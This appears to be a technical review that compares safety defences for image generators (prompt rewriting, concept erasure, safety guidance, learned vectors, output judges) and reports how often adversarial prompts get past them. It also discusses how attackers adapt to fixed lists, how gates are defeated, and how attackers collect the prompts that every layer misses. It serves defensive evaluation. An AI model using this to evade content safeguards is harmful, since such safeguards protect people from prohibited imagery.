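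Zhao and colleagues say that VALOR reduces unsafe outputs by "up to 100.00%" but do not tie the figure to a particular test. It matches the top of the range in their charts, which show VALOR removing 98% to 100% of the content that a detector had flagged across six I2P categories and four ready-made sets of adversarial prompts. Some pictures were still unsafe. On I2P's sexual prompts, VALOR raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe pictures from 67.9% to 92.7%, reducing the unsafe share by about 77%. RECE, a concept erasure method, did as well on the same prompts, with 92.9%.

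VALOR has a clearer advantage in how closely its pictures match the text. On those sexual prompts, its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, was 27.7, compared with 21.1 for RECE. But VALOR also scored higher than the unprotected generator, which got 26.7. This suggests that the team compared VALOR's pictures with the rewritten prompts rather than with what users had typed.

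VALOR needs no training on harmful prompts, but its designers chose the blocklist, the reference phrases and the sensitive combinations. On 412 prompts they wrote to test social norms, the safe share rose from 84.9% to 96.1% with one of the rewriting models. They did not test VALOR against someone who adapts to it, and a persistent user can learn to avoid fixed lists.

In a further experiment on social norms, 96.8% of pictures were safe when only the flagged prompts were rewritten, 97.3% when every prompt was rewritten, and 91.5% when none were. The benefit of the four checks here is therefore that they leave legitimate users' requests unchanged, since rewriting every prompt was at least as safe. It is uncertain how well they do this, because the false-alarm rate was 6.5% in this experiment but zero in the main results for the same pair of models. The smallest language model also missed up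 to a third of the prompts it should have caught. Rewriting added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt. That delay is noticeable on the fastest generators, which otherwise take less than two seconds, but minor on the slowest, which takes more than 35.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes the generator itself. In ESD, an early method, a frozen copy of the original network estimates the noise in a picture with the name of the unwanted concept, N(c), and without any prompt, N(0). The developer then trains the working copy to give a different answer when it sees that name:

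new estimate for c = N(0) − η × (N(c) − N(0))

The constant η sets the strength of the edit. The edited network steers away from the concept, opposite to the difference N(c) − N(0) that ordinary guidance follows. The change is permanent and adds no time to generation. However, the edit is based on a name for the concept, and every other description differs from that name to some degree.

Qi and colleagues found that ESD still failed on 32% of I2P's sexual prompts, 85% of the first optimised set and 78% of the second. Newer methods do better. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on I2P's sexual prompts and four ready-made adversarial sets. RECE failed on 6% of the I2P prompts but on up to 36% of one adversarial set. AdvUnlearn, whose training includes adversarial prompts, failed on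 at most 1.1% of any set.

AdvUnlearn's result is consistent with the *AEGIS* experiment, in which retraining on indirect prompts made erasure effective against those prompts. Neither result shows whether a tester could find prompts that defeat the retrained model.

### Pushing the picture away from prohibited content

Safety guidance leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the guidance formula at each step. If h is a list of keywords for prohibited content, the basic version is:

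guided estimate = N(0) + w × [(N(p) − N(0)) − m × (N(h) − N(0))]

The first difference pulls the picture towards the prompt, and the second, with strength m, pushes it away from the keywords. If, in one part of the picture, the prompt's pull is 1 and the pull towards prohibited content is 0.8 in the same direction, setting m to 0.5 leaves a pull of 0.6. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the best-known version, applies the push only where the picture seems to be heading towards prohibited content, to limit the effect on harmless scenes.

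SLD needs no training, but it is weak against optimised prompts. In Yousaf and colleagues' test, SLD at medium strength reduced the failure rate on I2P's sexual prompts from 34.3% to 20.8%. On one adversarial set, the rate was 98.1% with or without it. SLD's limited steering evidently cannot counteract prompts that steer the model very strongly towards nudity.

Qi and colleagues found that SLD's strongest setting had failure rates of 3% on I2P's non-sexual prompts and 49% on its sexual ones. They used different detectors for the two groups, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is the interference that Xiang and colleagues found, in which using one combined keyword list weakened protection against sexual content most.

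Guidance also slows image generation. Each step needs three noise estimates instead of the usual two, which should increase the time by about half. Jing and colleagues measured a much larger increase, from 0.58 to about 2.3 seconds per image, so inefficient software probably added to the delay.

### A learned vector with a gate

PromptSafe places a learned vector in front of the prompt's embedding, where it acts like an extra word but doesn't correspond to any real one. To train it, Jing and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as similar but safe ones. They kept 572 pairs in which the two prompts were close in meaning and the rewrite produced a safe picture.

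Training adjusts the vector until the generator, given the harmful prompt and the vector, estimates almost the same noise as it would for the safe rewrite. Training also aims to make the vector change nothing when the prompt is already safe. The researchers trained separate vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content.

These goals conflict. When the researchers gave safety only a tenth of the weight in training, 66.5% of sexual prompts still produced unsafe pictures. With a weight of 0.8 the rate fell to 1.0%, but the CLIP score dropped from 26.3 to 20.3. They therefore added a gate, a classifier that gives each prompt a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1 and scales the vector v accordingly:

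vector added to the prompt = γ × v

A prompt that scores 0.9 gets nearly the full correction, and one that scores 0.07, the average for harmless prompts, gets very little. In a test of the sexual category, the CLIP score was 26.3 with the gate and 22.6 without it.

With PromptSafe, the generator produced unsafe pictures for 2.36% of prompts in the four training categories, down from 38.2% without it. On five I2P categories absent from the training, such as hate and self-harm, the rate fell from 14.5% to 2.0%. On an unfamiliar set of optimised sexual prompts, it fell from 88% to 1.5%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts is unusually small. Using all four vectors together gave the best protection against sexual content, so they did not interfere with one another as combined guidance keywords do.

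The adaptive tests were less favourable. Jing and colleagues attacked a briefly trained version that started with a failure rate of 6.25%. Tampering with its training raised the rate to 9.13%, and altering the embedding that the gate reads raised it to 11.00%. The gate recognised 99% of malicious prompts before the attack and 70% afterwards. Users of a hosted service can do neither, because they can change only the text. The figures therefore show that the gate matters, but they do not predict how well an adaptive search for wordings would work.

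Generation took no measurable extra time. The main practical limit is that the vector is specific to one text encoder. It still worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which shares version 1.4's encoder, but was less effective on models with different encoders.

### Moving a safety direction between models

A developer who releases a new generator normally has to collect harmful prompts and repeat the safety training. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) by learning a correction in a language model and transferring it to image generators.

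They began with 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. For each pair they subtracted the language model's internal representation of the unsafe prompt from that of the safe one. The average difference is a direction that points from unsafe towards safe. They then ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and used the results to fit a map from one set of representations to the other. The map translates the safety direction, the researchers rescale it to suit the new model, and the program adds it to each token of every prompt:

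new representation = h + α × v

Here h is the token's original representation, v is the translated direction and α is the strength. The generator's developer never needs a harmful prompt.

The table shows the share of I2P prompts that produced an unsafe picture, with the FID score for ordinary pictures in brackets. Lower is better for both. The "native" direction comes from harmful prompts run through the generator's own encoder. The transferred directions come from Llama 3.1 and are converted with either a strict map, which can only rotate them, or a more flexible linear map.

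| Generator | No defence | Random direction | Native direction | Transferred, strict map | Transferred, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.1% (31.8) | 8.5% (35.3) | 3.8% (34.4) | 11.0% (35.5) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 28.6% (34.5) | 29.9% (36.6) | 9.6% (43.5) | 3.5% (49.1) | 12.4% (42.4) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (31.5) | 22.2% (42.1) | 16.3% (34.6) | 8.7% (43.1) | 17.1% (33.9) |
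| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (31.7) | 17.1% (45.8) | 9.1% (42.1) | 0.2% (73.5) | 10.5% (42.2) |

The flexible map nearly matched the native direction in both safety and quality, which is good evidence that the models represent safety in similar ways. The strict map had lower failure rates, but its FID more than doubled on Z-Image-Turbo, so some of the pictures may be safe because they have little recognisable content.

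The random directions serve as a control for this. On two of the four generators, pushing in a random direction removed over 40% of the unsafe pictures but considerably reduced quality. On Qwen-Image, the strict map reduced quality about as much as the random direction did but left far fewer unsafe pictures (8.7% against 22.2%), so the transferred direction does contain information about safety.

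The direction came from a dataset other than the two used for testing, I2P and a set of 1,000 ready-made optimised prompts. On the optimised prompts, the strict map cut failure rates from 21–40% to 0.1–7.6%. Neither test used prompts adapted to the defence.

Unlike PromptSafe, the method makes the same adjustment to harmless prompts as to harmful ones. Poppi and colleagues got a better balance with separate directions for each category, but their best version used the benchmark's labels to choose among them. A working service would have to predict the category from the prompt.

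### Judging the finished picture

A multimodal judge, such as a vision-language model, receives the finished picture, the written policy and sometimes the prompt. It checks the picture against each rule and reports any violations. The software then shows or withholds the picture.

Specific instructions help a great deal, as GPT-5.4's results in FVH-Bench showed, but those instructions followed the benchmark's own categories, so the best result applies only to familiar material. Specialised detectors can do far worse on unfamiliar material, as QwenGuard did on *UnsafeBench*.

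White Circle's search against GPT-Image-2 is the closest thing to an adaptive test, and OpenAI's monitor was presumably active during it. The results cover the whole system, so they do not show how many of the failures an output judge alone would have let through.

Qi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion's original filter, which checks the generated picture. On the first optimised set, it let through only 7% of the sexual prompts, while ESD failed on 85%. Strange wording doesn't help an attacker much if the nudity is visible in the picture. But the filter let through 94% of the non-sexual prompts in the same set, because none of its stored concepts covers violence.

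An output judge does not alter the pictures it passes. Its drawbacks are the wasted computation used to generate pictures it then withholds, the time a second model takes to inspect each picture, and over-refusal when it withholds a legitimate one.

### The hidden damage to ordinary pictures

Researchers usually use two scores to check whether a defence has damaged a generator. FID compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and CLIPScore compares the embedding of each picture with that of its prompt. Both can miss wrong counts and colours. If a user asks for three red kites over a beach and gets two blue ones, the picture may still look realistic, without worsening FID, and CLIPScore may hardly change because the picture still shows kites and a beach.

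Yousaf and colleagues measured this kind of error with TIFA, a test that breaks each prompt into questions. For the kites, the questions might be how many there are and what colour they are. The test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated image, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The next table compares the defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate is the average for nudity across I2P's sexual prompts and four adversarial sets.

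| Defence | Attack success rate | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 33.4 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
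| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, is the clearest example. Its FID is better than the unprotected generator's, but it scores 4.7 points lower on TIFA and 13 points lower on questions about food. CLIPScore was about the same for every category of question, so it did not reveal the problem with food. AdvUnlearn has the best safety result but loses 13 points on TIFA, so some of its safety may come from a reduced ability to draw what anyone asks for.

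CLIPScore ranks the nine rows in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, so the case against it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It understates the damage and doesn't show where it occurs, but a developer who used it to choose between these methods would have made much the same choices as one who used TIFA. FID is more misleading because it makes DES look like an improvement.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. Retraining it to move unsafe prompts somewhere safe also squeezes harmless prompts together, so "two kites" and "three kites" become harder for the generator to tell apart. They measure the squeeze by the spread of the embeddings:

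spread = average of |z − z̄|²

Here z is a prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of these embeddings. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value. The researchers also compared each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after DES, dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. A prompt that keeps three of its five neighbours scores 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. DES averaged 0.52, and the categories in which it scored lowest tended to lose most on TIFA.

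SAGE, the researchers' own method, adds two penalties to DES training. One applies when the spread falls below its original value, and the other when similarities between neighbouring prompts change. TIFA rose from 71.6 to 75.4, while the attack success rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the geometry and the damage largely disappeared.

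Preserving the original geometry can also bring back content the defence was meant to remove. In a smaller test, the attack success rate with a simpler version of the neighbour penalty was 4.3% instead of 1.1%, apparently because the original geometry links some harmless prompts to nudity. The final version compensates for this link.

SAGE's results are less impressive outside its main setting. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average attack success rate was 12.2%, and TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7. When SAGE was extended to violence, hate and other subjects, only 1.4% of I2P prompts produced unsafe pictures, but CLIPScore fell to 24.9. Judging by methods in the table with similar CLIPScores, that could mean a loss of five or six points on TIFA.

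SafeGuider and VALOR mostly avoid this problem because they leave unflagged prompts alone. PromptSafe and the transferred directions alter harmless prompts too, and their main tests assess quality with CLIP scores, FID and LPIPS, which measures visual similarity. A TIFA test could reveal errors that those scores miss.

### Why layers add up to less than expected

If one layer misses 10% of prohibited requests and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that both will miss only 1%. That is true only if their errors are independent. In general:

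share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

Suppose 90% of prohibited requests are easy and each of two layers misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses 91% of those. Each layer alone misses 10% of prohibited requests, but the two together miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3%. The second layer catches less than a fifth of the prohibited requests that get past the first, although it catches 90% of prohibited requests on its own.

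Layers that use the same information are likely to fail on the same prompts. SafeGuider's recogniser and PromptSafe's gate both read embeddings from CLIP's text encoder, so a harmful prompt that gets past one may also get past the other. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap. Some apparent layers are not separate, because one depends on the other to detect harm. If PromptSafe's gate gives a harmful prompt a score of zero, the formula also multiplies the protective vector by zero, so the vector has no effect. SafeGuider edits only the prompts that its recogniser flags. VALOR, however, also checks the finished picture, which can catch a request that all its text checks missed.

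OpenAI's layer-by-layer test of Images 2.0 shows that when one layer reads the prompt and the other inspects the picture, the overlap in what they miss can be modest. In both modes, the image layer would have caught violations that the prompt layer missed at almost the same rate as violations overall. But these rates are averages over a fixed set of prompts, and someone who tries many prompts and keeps only those that work will collect the ones that both layers miss, however rare they are.

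Separate error rates for similar filters are much less informative about how the filters would perform together. Qi and colleagues found that commercial text filters from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon missed 91%, 82% and 85% of I2P's sexual prompts, though some of these misses may be correct because I2P contains many harmless prompts. If the filters' errors were independent, using all three would miss 63%. Without results for individual prompts, the true figure could be anywhere from 58%, if no two filters catch the same prompt, to 82%, if the best filter catches everything the others do. In one test, the same filters wrongly blocked 1%, 2% and 4% of harmless captions, so using all three would block between 4% and 7%.
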